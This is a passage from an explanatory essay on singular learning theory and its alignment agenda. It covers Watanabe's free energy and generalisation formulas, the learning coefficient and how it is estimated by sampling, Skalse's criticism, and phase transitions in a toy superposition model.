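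The paper also considers the objection that networks may be too complicated to understand. It replies that interpretability researchers have already found a good deal of structure in large language models, but concedes that it may not be possible to understand networks as deeply as safety requires.

### Geometry beyond neural networks

Watanabe's theorems apply to any family of probability models that meets certain technical conditions, not only to neural networks. Many such families are singular. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) expect models to be singular when they compute their predictions with hidden variables, a hierarchy of steps or several interacting modules. They also extended the geometry to computer programs.

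A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other by consulting that machine's table. Rule tables are discrete, so ordinary programs have no continuous loss landscape to study. Murfet and Troiani create one by replacing each table entry with a set of probabilities over the possible entries, which the universal machine samples afresh each time it consults that entry. An ordinary program is then a point at which every entry is certain, and nearby points are slightly unreliable versions of the program. If the program solves its task, the point is a minimum of the loss and has a local learning coefficient, just as a trained network does.

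The shape of the landscape around that point depends on how the program runs. For each entry i and input x, let g_i(x) be the number of ways in which misreading the entry once makes the program answer wrongly. Then

½ · ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = the average over x of g_i(x) · g_j(x)

where w_i and w_j measure the noise in entries i and j, and H is a polynomial with the same learning coefficient as the loss. The left-hand side is a curvature, and the right-hand side counts errors. The landscape is flat to this order along an entry if misreading it never matters, and also along any combination of entries whose effects cancel.

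Murfet and Troiani worked this out for a program that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The space of noisy versions has 30 dimensions. On the six strings of one or two letters, the landscape curves in only four of those dimensions. In 24 of the others, a single misreading never changes the answer, and in the remaining two, the effects of different misreadings cancel. One of the four curved dimensions corresponds to the rule for reading an A after the machine has already accepted the string, where an error would undo a correct answer.

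Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different learning coefficients, and a Bayesian with enough data will favour the one with the lower coefficient. The paper calls the idea that the posterior depends on how a model computes, as well as on what it predicts, structural Bayesianism. It hypothesises that the idea also applies to neural networks.

The paper's caveats show how much that hypothesis assumes. The geometry depends on the choice of universal machine. Someone could build one that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of computing it, and the landscape would then not reflect the structure of that part. Murfet and Troiani add that most ways of making programs continuous would show no deep relation between geometry and structure. They had to construct one that does, whereas nobody designed neural networks to have this property. The paper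 proves that a landscape's geometry can reflect a program's structure, but only experiments can show how far this is true of transformers.

A later result connects the learning coefficient to an idealised theory of prediction. Solomonoff's distribution, M, gives each string of data a probability by adding up all the programs that print it, with a program of ℓ bits counting for 2^(−ℓ). Take any computable statistical model that meets Watanabe's conditions. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved that

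−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where L is the loss of the model's best parameters on the n observations, λ and m are its learning coefficient and multiplicity, and O(1) is a term that, with high probability, stays bounded as n grows. The left-hand side is the length of the data's description under Solomonoff's scheme. A model that fits well and has a low learning coefficient therefore guarantees a short description. The reverse does not follow, because the formula is only an upper bound.

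This brings the mathematics close to agent foundations, because Solomonoff's distribution is the basis for prediction in AIXI, a theoretical agent that would choose the best actions across all computable environments. But the learning coefficient bears only on how AIXI would predict, not on what it would want or how it would choose, which are central concerns of agent foundations. A theorem about agents would cover every agent, but somebody would have to show that a particular network counts as one. Watanabe's theorems apply more directly to a network's loss landscape and don't address goals. Resolution, which is interested in both subjects, groups agent foundations with game theory, and singular learning theory with other theories of learning.

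### Better control of the present method

The agenda does not ask companies to replace neural networks or gradient descent. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, aims to find the factors that influence learning and turn them into "levers of control". Wang and Murfet have tried one such lever, reweighting the training data to speed up or delay the formation of a circuit. Resolution expects singular learning theory to provide levers but not to determine how to set them. The theory might show when to intervene in training, but other research, such as scalable oversight, would have to determine what behaviour to aim for. A company could add tools like these to its existing process, and Resolution suggests that early uses could be changes to post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

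The long-term goals are much larger but rely on the same method. Hoogland compares them to materials science, where researchers can sometimes start from the properties they want and work out a recipe. The equivalent would be to specify an AI's capabilities and values and then calculate which training data would produce them.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* describes a goal closer to pure mathematics. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic, a program in a certain simple language is also a record of the steps that built it. The founders hoped to read a network's history of transitions in the same way, as a record of the program it had become. That would be a foundational result about a prosaic system. The work on Turing machines begins to develop the underlying mathematics, but for programs that people write by hand.

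### Theorems and measurements

Researchers in this field count both theorems and measurements as progress, and use each to check the other. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which directions of automated research look promising. They also expect their theories and proofs to address toy versions of the problem, so an experiment could still add confidence after a formal proof.

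Deep learning theorists outside alignment see the work as part of their own project. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. They say it should start from the basic equations of training, make quantitative predictions and test them, as physics does. They expect it to favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. In their view, singular learning theory and developmental interpretability have the same goal but use different tools, based on Bayesian learning and the geometry of the loss. However, they list the work among neighbouring approaches, not among the five bodies of research they use to support their argument. The Bayesian starting point also fits awkwardly with their demand that every assumption should eventually follow from a description of training, because the link between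 Bayesian learning and gradient descent is still a hypothesis.

Kosoy pointed out the same gap around the end of 2024, in a mostly favourable review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability* for a yearly exercise in which readers of the forum LessWrong reassess older posts. Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment because it was among the few that tried to understand deep learning "head on" and had a powerful mathematical tool that might suit the job. Kosoy also praised its balance of theory and experiment.

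Kosoy was less convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study. Singular learning theory might explain why networks generalise whether or not they learn in sudden steps, and Kosoy thought generalisation should be central because alignment methods have to generalise correctly. A sufficiently universal theory might even help to specify how an AI could infer human values, since human behaviour also comes from a learning algorithm. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had argued in a comment on the post that transitions are the moments that matter most for safety, because observers can extrapolate a network's behaviour while it changes slowly but their extrapolations fail at a transition. The two views are compatible, since Wentworth was discussing when to watch a network, while Kosoy was discussing what a theory should explain.

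Kosoy's more serious reservation is that the theory lacks two essential pieces. One is an account of how ideal Bayesian inference relates to gradient descent. Kosoy suggested extending the theory to an algorithm that computers can run, such as a random sampling method that approaches the Bayesian answer over time. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the sampling takes, much as the learning coefficient determines how much data learning needs. The other piece is an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models, for instance why transformers work so well. Kosoy wrote that with both pieces, singular learning theory would become the theory for understanding deep learning, and perhaps learning in general.

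### The mathematics, the tools and the agenda

The mathematics is foundational but not prosaic. Its theorems hold for Turing machines as well as transformers, and they don't assume that advanced AI will resemble today's systems. This generality is also why the theory lacks an account of neural networks, since a theorem about every singular model cannot by itself explain what distinguishes a good architecture from a bad one.

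The measuring tools are prosaic, and they depend on the theorems less than their names suggest. They need a trained model with continuous weights and a loss, so they could still be used if another architecture replaced the transformer, but not on a system that did not learn by adjusting weights. The learning coefficient is a limit, whereas the standard estimator samples weights at a finite distance from the trained ones. In a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that the estimator's usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the settings were tight enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the prior.

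The researchers therefore changed one component at a time, within a region where the predictions stayed the same. Across 154 checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature tracked changes in its causal effect on a bracket-matching task, with a median correlation of 0.51, though much of this came from a trend shared by the whole model. Curvature is an older statistical measure that does not require singular learning theory, so a useful measurement of this kind supports the tools but is only weak evidence for the theory behind them.

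The description fits the alignment agenda best. The agenda assumes that people will build advanced AI by training neural networks on data, and its goal is to explain in general how data produce behaviour and to ground that explanation in theorems. But "applied" overstates the connection between the mathematics and deep learning. The agenda requires Watanabe's theorems to describe both a network's loss landscape and the path that gradient descent takes across it, and they can be true of the landscape without describing the path.

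## What do the theorems guarantee, and over what do they average?

The alignment agenda relies on two formulas that Watanabe proved. The free energy formula describes where the posterior concentrates as data accumulate, and the generalisation formula gives a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data. Both hold under conditions that large networks may not meet, and both describe typical results rather than the worst case.

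### The free energy formula

Suppose that n observations, X₁ to X_n, are independent draws from a true distribution q. A model with parameters w gives an observation x the probability p(x|w), and the prior gives each parameter setting a density φ(w). The loss on the sample is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(X_i|w)

and L(w) is the average loss over everything q could produce. Let w₀ be a setting that minimises L. The free energy of the whole model is

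F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n L_n(w)) dw

The integral is the probability that the model and prior together gave to the data before seeing them. F_n is therefore large when the data were surprising. It is also the length of a code for the data based on the model, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives its value for large n as

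F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

The first term is the length of the encoded data when the best setting is already known. The second is the extra length needed because that setting is not known in advance. It depends on the learning coefficient λ, which measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. The multiplicity m makes a small correction, and O_p(1) is a random remainder that does not grow with n. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used to compare models since 1978.

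Watanabe illustrated the formula with linear networks that had six inputs, six outputs and between one and six hidden units. The data came from a network with three hidden units. He drew 100 data sets of 500 examples each and estimated the free energy of all six models on each set. The three-unit model had the lowest estimate every time. He also compared estimates of λ with the exact values.

| Hidden units | Weights | Half the weights | Exact λ | Average estimate of λ |
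|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

Going from three hidden units to six doubles the number of weights but raises λ by only 3.5.

### The generalisation formula

A Bayesian does not choose one setting of the weights. To predict a new observation, the Bayesian averages p(x|w) over the posterior, which gives the predictive distribution p(x|X₁, …, X_n). The generalisation error G_n is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to this distribution, or the average number of extra nats needed to encode a new observation because the prediction is imperfect. If the model can represent q exactly,

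E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n)

where E is an average over data sets and o(1/n) is a term that becomes negligible beside 1/n.

The formula is closely related to the free energy, F_n. The difference F_{n+1} − F_n is the extra code length needed for one more observation after seeing the first n. Its average is the expected error plus the entropy of q, which no predictor can avoid. Watanabe (2022) notes in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that this relation is exact for every n. When one observation arrives, the λ log n term grows by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. Murfet and colleagues sketch this derivation.

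With 500 examples, the six-unit network in the table has an expected error of about 17/500, or 0.034 nats. A regular model with 72 parameters would have an expected error of 0.072 nats. If no setting of the weights reproduces q, the gap between q and the best setting is added to this error, and more data do not reduce that gap.

### What the assumptions exclude

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
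| The examples are independent draws from one distribution | Data that depend on the model's earlier outputs, as in reinforcement learning, or that somebody picks in response to its progress |
| New inputs come from the same distribution | New kinds of user, changed circumstances and inputs from an attacker |
| The parameters lie in a bounded set, and their number stays fixed as n grows | The practice of enlarging a network along with its data |
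| The prior is smooth and gives weight to the best settings | Priors that rule out the best answer |
| The log-probabilities are analytic functions of the weights (they equal their own Taylor series nearby) | Networks with kinks, including those built from rectified linear units |
| All the best settings make the same predictions under q | Ties between settings that disagree |
| Near the best settings, the mean advantage of the best over its neighbours is at least a fixed multiple of the mean squared advantage | Many cases in which a singular model cannot represent q |

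Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. Engineers can replace rectified linear units with smooth functions that behave almost identically, and mathematicians have extended parts of the theory to training and test data from different distributions. The choice of prior matters more. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often use to avoid favouring any answer, is zero at singular settings. The theory still applies with this prior, but λ is at least d/2, so the advantage of singular models disappears.

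The last assumption in the table is the most troublesome. Let f(x, w) be the log of p(x|w₀)/p(x|w), which measures how much better the best setting w₀ fits the observation x than w does. The assumption requires a constant c > 0 such that E[f] ≥ c · E[f²] for every w close enough to the best settings. Without it, the average advantage of the best settings can shrink faster than the noise around it as w approaches them, and a sample may not reveal which setting is better. The condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution or is regular. Watanabe notes that it generally fails otherwise, and according to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, the free energy then grows differently.

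A language model is singular, and probably no setting of its weights reproduces exactly the process by which people write. The assumption that some setting does is therefore hardest to justify for the networks that matter most for safety.

### Inputs, data sets, the posterior and the limit

The generalisation error averages over inputs, weighted by how often q produces them. If a network's excess log loss is 10 nats on one input in a million and zero elsewhere, the error is 0.00001 nats. Inputs that q never produces do not affect the error. The two bracket-matching algorithms that Wang and Murfet studied agree on all the training data, so both have zero error under that distribution, although they disagree on strings outside it. Their learning coefficients can still differ, and the posterior may favour one of them, but λ/n does not depend on which one the designer wanted.

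The formula for E[G_n] also averages over data sets. An unlucky sample can produce a worse predictor than average, and the mean alone doesn't limit how much worse. The free energy formula holds for the data set drawn, but its remainder is random. The remainder stays within fixed limits with high probability, though it can exceed them for exceptional samples.

Predictions averaged over the posterior are better than those of a typical single network, but companies deploy a single setting of the weights. For a setting drawn at random from the posterior, Murfet gives the expected error as (λ + ν)/n, plus the gap that remains at the best setting. The singular fluctuation, ν, measures how much the settings in the posterior disagree about individual examples. In a regular model that contains the truth, ν equals λ, so the expected error of a single draw is twice that of the averaged prediction. This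 expected error is still a mean over draws, so a dangerous setting with a thousandth of the posterior probability would barely affect it.

For the averaged predictor, the expected error on new examples exceeds the expected error on training examples by 2ν/n, where ν is the fluctuation. A statistician can estimate this gap from the training data without knowing q or λ, and the estimate is valid for new examples from the same q.

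Both formulas describe the limit of large n. They don't specify how large n must be for them to be accurate, and what counts as large depends on the model. Watanabe warns in the *Review* that even a huge data set is far from infinite for a deep network. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that with finite data the approximation errors could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Murfet considers this an empirical question, and reports that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in toy models. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as "inherently asymptotic" and develops a version for finite samples.

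### Choosing between two regions

The difference between the free energies of two regions of parameter space determines the posterior odds between them, as in the comparison of an aligned solution with a shortcut. Suppose that one region is simpler, with a λ lower by 10, but fits worse, with a loss higher by 0.01. Leaving out the smaller terms, the log of the odds in its favour is

10 log n − 0.01 n

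This is positive as long as n/log n is below 1,000, which means up to about 9,100 examples.

| Examples | Odds on the simpler region | Error from the other region's extra λ (10/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10²⁵ to 1 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | about 10¹⁵ to 1 | 0.002 |
| 9,000 | 3 to 1 | 0.0011 |
| 9,500 | 1 to 30 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 1 to 2,700 | 0.0010 |

Between 9,000 and 10,000 examples, nearly all of the posterior shifts abruptly from one region to the other, even though the kind of data has not changed.

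The posterior is also slow to switch. A learner confined to the simpler region incurs an extra loss of 0.01 from its worse fit, and one confined to the more complex region incurs 10/n from its extra complexity. Beyond 1,000 examples the more complex region predicts better, yet the posterior stays with the simpler one for another 8,100 examples, because the free energy sums the loss on every prediction since the first and the more complex region did badly at the start. Watanabe says in the *Review* that the region the posterior selects need not be the one that generalises best, and that such jumps make it difficult to diagnose whether learning is going wrong. An observer who didn't already know about the more complex region could not foresee the switch from the odds at 5,000 examples.

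The figure of 9,100 examples is only a typical value. If the more accurate region contains the truth, the difference in loss on a single example has a variance of about twice its mean, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.14. Over 9,100 examples, the standard deviation of the total difference is about 13 nats. Near the switch, each further example lowers the log odds by only 0.009, so chance variation of this size moves the switch by about 1,500 examples in either direction. The prior has less influence, since one that favoured one region by 100 to 1 would move the switch by about 500 examples.

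### One truth at a time

Watanabe's formulas take a single true distribution q and describe what happens as the sample size n grows. For each q, n · E[G_n] stays close to λ once n is large enough, but how large depends on q. A uniform theorem would give one sample size that works for every q. Because nobody knows q in practice, a developer with a million examples cannot tell from a theorem like Watanabe's whether a million is enough.

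Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, studied how the formula behaves when the truth lies close to a singularity but not on it. The details appear in a companion paper, *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*. Their model predicts

y = a · (b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) + noise

where a and the N numbers b_j are the parameters, and the e_j are fixed functions of the input. If the true signal is zero, every setting with a = 0 or all the b_j = 0 is correct. These settings form a singular set, and λ is 1/2. If the signal has any other fixed value, λ is N/2.

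When N = 10, the expected error is eventually 5/n for every non-zero signal, but only 0.5/n for a zero one. At any finite n, the error changes continuously with the signal's size s, which is the size of a times the length of the vector b. Watanabe and Amari show that the error depends on s√n, and by their expansion it comes within about 6% of 5/n when s√n is 10. A signal of size 0.1 reaches that point after 10,000 examples, and one of size 0.001 after 100 million. However large the sample, the error for some weaker non-zero signals is still close to a tenth of what the formula predicts.

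In this case the learner does better than the formula, but it can also do worse. When N is 2 or 3, some signals near the singularity give a larger error than a regular model with N parameters would have. For N = 2 this happens whenever s√n is above 2.8, and for N = 3 only when it is between 3.8 and 6.8. The excess is small, roughly 3% for N = 2 when s√n is 4. When N is 4 or more, the singular model always does better than the regular one.

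The same paper describes a more serious effect on model selection. Suppose a statistician uses the free energy to choose between this model and one that predicts no signal. If the signal shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the data grow, the statistician will, for large n, almost certainly conclude that there is no signal. The same conservatism kept the posterior in the simpler region for 8,100 examples too many. It can leave a weak but real pattern, such as a rare exception to a rule, unlearned.

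### What uniform bounds cost

Classical learning theory does supply uniform guarantees. The best known use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension D of a class of functions, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner sorts inputs into two categories by picking the function in the class with the fewest training errors. On the order of D/ε² examples are then enough, at any fixed level of confidence, to bring its error rate within ε of the best in the class. This holds whatever distribution the data come from, and the required sample size is finite and explicit.

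The guarantee is almost useless for large networks. With a VC dimension of one billion and an ε of 1%, the bound requires something like 10 trillion labelled examples. Tighter constants would not fix the underlying problem. Networks with 500,000 parameters learn to recognise handwritten digits from 50,000 images and do well on new ones, but a network of that size can also label the training images correctly while giving random labels to the test images. A bound that applies to every function in the class has to cover the second network too, and both networks give the same labels on the training data.

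Watanabe's formula avoids this problem by describing the particular functions that a Bayesian learner favours for a particular true distribution. It can therefore give small errors for models with many parameters, but it cannot provide a guarantee that covers all true distributions at once.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the 2023 summit, argued later that year in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A network with more parameters than training examples can represent many functions that fit the data, and most of them would do badly on new inputs, so an explanation has to show why training usually finds a good one. Skalse attributes this to the prior and to the parameter–function map, which determines what function each setting of the weights computes. Watanabe's theorems hold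 for almost any prior and any analytic map, so in Skalse's view they cannot explain why training finds functions that generalise. A low λ means that a solution is simple for a particular learner, but simplicity in that sense may have nothing to do with which function is right.

Skalse illustrated this with a learner for polynomials that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

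The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1) equally well. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower λ because more parameter changes leave it unaltered, so the learner would prefer the more complicated function.

The example does not quite work, because λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the family if the inputs vary enough to tell the polynomials apart. According to Watanabe's *Review*, when losses depend on separate parameters, the λ of their sum is the sum of their λs, and the λ of their product is the smallest of their λs. Each of the five coefficients therefore contributes 1/2, whether or not its true value is zero. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the log log n term in the free energy slightly favours the constant.

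Skalse's general point still holds, because a different learner does have the property. This learner has one parameter, w, and predicts (1 + w³)x². If the true function is x², the best setting is w = 0, the loss rises as w⁶, and λ is 1/6. If the true function is zero everywhere, the best setting is w = −1, the loss rises as (w + 1)² nearby, and λ is 1/2. For large n, the learner therefore has a third as much error on the parabola as on the zero function, although most people would consider the zero function simpler. Murfet agreed in reply that such learners exist. He explained that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting of a given model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a function, is defined without reference to a learner.

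Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how models with far too many parameters can generalise at all, when classical formulas penalise every parameter. He thinks the theory nearly settles this, apart from doubts about the large-n limit, the condition on the variance and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the data people care about. He said the theory is far from explaining this, since it does not identify what distinguishes networks from other singular models or what makes data "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

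Murfet also conceded that some introductions to the theory had misled readers, and that people at the 2023 meeting believed the theory had resolved the second part. One introduction had treated complex singularities, simpler functions and better generalisation as equivalent. Murfet thought the theory was mainly valuable for understanding phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it might be useful there.

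Other commenters argued that real networks differ from the polynomial learner in a way that favours the theory. The polynomial's symmetries are the same throughout parameter space, which is consistent with λ being 5/2 everywhere. A network has additional freedom where it computes something simple. For example, the graph of a small network of rectified linear units is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. If data come from a network with three neurons and the learner has four, the spare neuron's weights have room to vary, and λ is lower than it would be if fitting the data required all four. Murfet and colleagues had noted in 2020 that a model is more singular when the true distribution is simple relative to it.

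Skalse accepted that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but argued that this is an extra assumption about networks and about the world. The spare-neuron argument explains good generalisation only if a small network describes whatever produced the data well. Skalse preferred to study the parameter–function map directly, citing evidence that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to compute simple functions. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought this work could count as learning theory for singular models, and that someone might connect it to λ.

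Skalse is right that the theorems can be used to predict error from a value of λ, but do not show that λ will be low for the intended behaviour. The alignment argument from training data has the same gap, since a proof that learning favours low λ would give no assurance if a misaligned shortcut had a lower λ than the intended behaviour.

### How much of λ can anyone calculate?

Murfet's reply leaves open why networks trained on natural data have low loss, low λ and low ν. Mathematicians can answer this for λ only in fairly simple models. They know its exact value for linear networks of any depth and for some networks with one hidden layer. Kurumadani's 2026 paper *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives an upper bound on λ for more activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their inputs), including swish, a smooth relative of the rectified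 linear unit.

Kurumadani explains the bound with a shopping analogy. Each shelf holds items at one price, and the shopper buys the cheapest first until the money runs out, the shelves are empty or the shopper has enough. The bound on 2λ is the number of items bought, including fractions of an item. The activation function's Taylor series determines the prices, the number of spare input weights determines the budget, and the number of spare output weights determines how many items are enough.

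Suppose a network has one input, one output and 100 hidden tanh neurons, and the true output is always zero. The Taylor series of tanh has only odd powers, so the bound counts terms of degree 1, 3, 5 and so on until their degrees add up to 100. The first ten odd numbers add up to exactly 100, so ten terms count. The bound on λ is half that number, 5, which matches the known exact value for a single input. The network has 200 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have a λ of 100.

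With more inputs the bound can be loose. In a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, where the true function is again zero, the bound is 5,000, the exact value is 3,750, and half the number of weights is 10,000. An upper bound gives a cautious prediction of error, because the true λ/n cannot be larger. It is less helpful for deciding which of two solutions the posterior will favour, because that depends on the difference between their λs, and overestimating either one can reverse the answer.

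All of Kurumadani's results assume that the network can represent the truth exactly, and Kurumadani leaves networks with more than one hidden layer to future work. For a transformer trained on text, nobody can calculate λ from the architecture and the data, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling weights near those found in training.

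## Do the theorems describe networks trained by gradient descent?

The theorems only partly describe networks trained by gradient descent, because they are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner compares all settings of the weights at once, while gradient descent reaches only the settings along its path. A region of weight space can therefore hold nearly all of the posterior probability even if no training run ever enters it.

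A training run also usually makes many passes through a fixed data set, so the number of examples n stays the same while the weights change. Watanabe's free energy formula predicts the sample size at which the posterior switches regions, but it has no term for the training step, learning rate or batch size.

The usual argument for a connection is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy because each step uses a random batch. With a constant step size, the weights can behave roughly like samples from a flattened posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) relies on this approximation but says that a complete theory of the connection is still missing. One difficulty is that the noise disappears if a network fits every training example perfectly. Every batch then has zero gradient, so the weights stop changing,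 whereas a Bayesian sampler would keep moving.

### Estimating the coefficient around trained weights

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can be measured without settling how training found the weights. Call the trained weights w\*. In principle, someone could compute the free energy of a small ball around w\*, subtract n · L_n(w\*), where L_n is the loss on the sample, and divide by log n. But the free energy is an integral over all the weights in the ball, which nobody can compute for a large network. Lau and colleagues replace it with an average that a computer can estimate:

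1. Define a distribution over weights w proportional to exp(−(n/log n) · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖²). The first term favours low loss, and the second pulls the weights back toward w\*. Dividing n by log n flattens the distribution by the amount at which, by a theorem of Watanabe's, the average loss reveals the free energy.
2. Starting at w\*, pick a random batch of data and change the weights by (ε/2) · [γ(w\* − w) − (n/log n) · gradient of the batch loss], plus random noise of variance ε in every weight. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
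3. Repeat for thousands of steps, and discard the early ones, during which the loss is still rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps. The estimate is (n/log n) · (average loss − L_n(w\*)).

With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,400. For the earlier two-weight loss w₁² + w₂², if we ignore the pull and treat the sample loss as exact, the average loss is 1/72,400, so the estimate is 1, which is correct. For the other loss, w₁²w₂², λ is 1/2, but a perfect sampler would give an estimate of about 0.42. The estimate is too low because the multiplicity is 2, and the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n.

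Real samplers are not perfect, and the answer depends on three settings in particular.

| Setting | If it is too small | If it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, ε | The sampler doesn't spread out in time, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors push the estimate up, or the run diverges |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The only cost is computing time |
| Strength of the pull, γ | The sampler can wander off to a region of lower loss, which makes the estimate negative | The pull swamps the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the local geometry |

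Lau and colleagues find that the step size matters most. They choose it by calculating how often an exact sampling method would accept the steps and aiming for 90–95%. They recommend a γ between 1 and 10. The average loss matches the free energy of the distribution with the pull, but they only conjecture that this distribution has the same coefficient as a small ball around w\*. Nobody has worked out which values of γ would make that true.

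### How accurate are the estimates?

Deep linear networks provide the best test, because mathematicians know their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and tuned the sampler once for each size range. The largest networks needed five times as many sampling steps as the smallest, and each step had to be 1/25 the size. The estimates stayed close to the exact values even at weights that SGD had found, rather than at a known minimum.

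The data in this test came from linear networks too, so Watanabe's condition on the variance held automatically. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfy it.

It is also unclear why the sampler works at all. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the standard convergence theorems limit how fast the gradient can grow with distance, and that a deep linear network exceeds this limit because its loss, with N layers, is a polynomial of degree 2N. The simplest example is the loss w⁴, whose gradient is 4w³. With any fixed step size, a step taken far enough from zero overshoots and lands further away than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. Reducing the step size only moves the region where this happens further from zero. For losses of this kind, mathematicians had already proved that the full-data version of the algorithm diverges.

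Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested only whether samplers capture the geometry near one minimum, rather than trying to sample the whole posterior. They compared five algorithms on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The most faithful one scales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. They say that explaining the samplers' local success is an open theoretical problem.

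The estimator needs more care outside this test bed. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, estimated the coefficient at 18 checkpoints of small transformers trained on arithmetic, and tuned the sampler separately for each. Only 11 of the 18 runs converged to a positive value. A negative estimate is an obvious failure, since λ is always positive, but a positive estimate that is too low because the sampler stopped early can't be recognized as wrong from its value alone.

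Even a perfect estimate would describe only the landscape around weights that training had already found. It would not explain why training went there.

### Polygons in a toy network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the solutions where the posterior concentrates with those that gradient descent reaches, using a network small enough to study both. The network compresses six numbers into two, and its task is to reconstruct all six from those two. Only one of the six is non-zero at a time. The network represents inputs as directions in the plane, and in its main solutions these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

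| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon fits better but is more complex. Its extra corner fixes two weights and a bias that could vary freely in the pentagon, and each of the three adds 1/2 to λ. Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. They then drew samples from the posterior, using ten data sets of each size, and counted the corners in each sample. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples, although the samples were hard to classify below about 400 examples. This is a good result for a formula that strictly holds only in the limit of infinite data.

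Chen and colleagues also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. One set of runs started near four-cornered solutions, and another 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. Runs in both sets paused on plateaus where the loss matched that of a known polygon solution. When the loss dropped to the next plateau, the estimated λ generally rose. The same solutions therefore play a role in both SGD training and the Bayesian posterior, as one would expect if the loss landscape shapes both.

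The transitions did not match as well. The switch from pentagon to hexagon was the clearest one in the posterior, but it never appeared in training, even with 1,000 examples, by which point the posterior had already moved to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the crossing may be very unlikely at any given step. They add that some regions could be too far apart for gradient descent to move between, or separated by a barrier of high loss.

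"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes a weaker link between training and the posterior, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one region to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The paper's analysis supported this for all but two of the observed transitions and was inconclusive for those two. The hypothesis does not imply that training will follow the posterior, and it does not specify when transitions happen. The usual theorems also don't strictly cover the four-cornered solutions, because the loss isn't analytic there. The estimator of the local learning coefficient gave negative values at the most degenerate solutions, though it still ranked them correctly.

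The hypothesis is also rather easy to satisfy. Murfet explains that, for large enough n, the only real requirement for a Bayesian counterpart is that λ be higher in the new region. If a training transition lowers the loss and raises λ, the free energy formula implies that the posterior will make the same switch at some sample size. Measuring a rise in λ is therefore evidence that the Bayesian transition exists, but not that it explains what happened in training.

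### Grokking as a choice between regions

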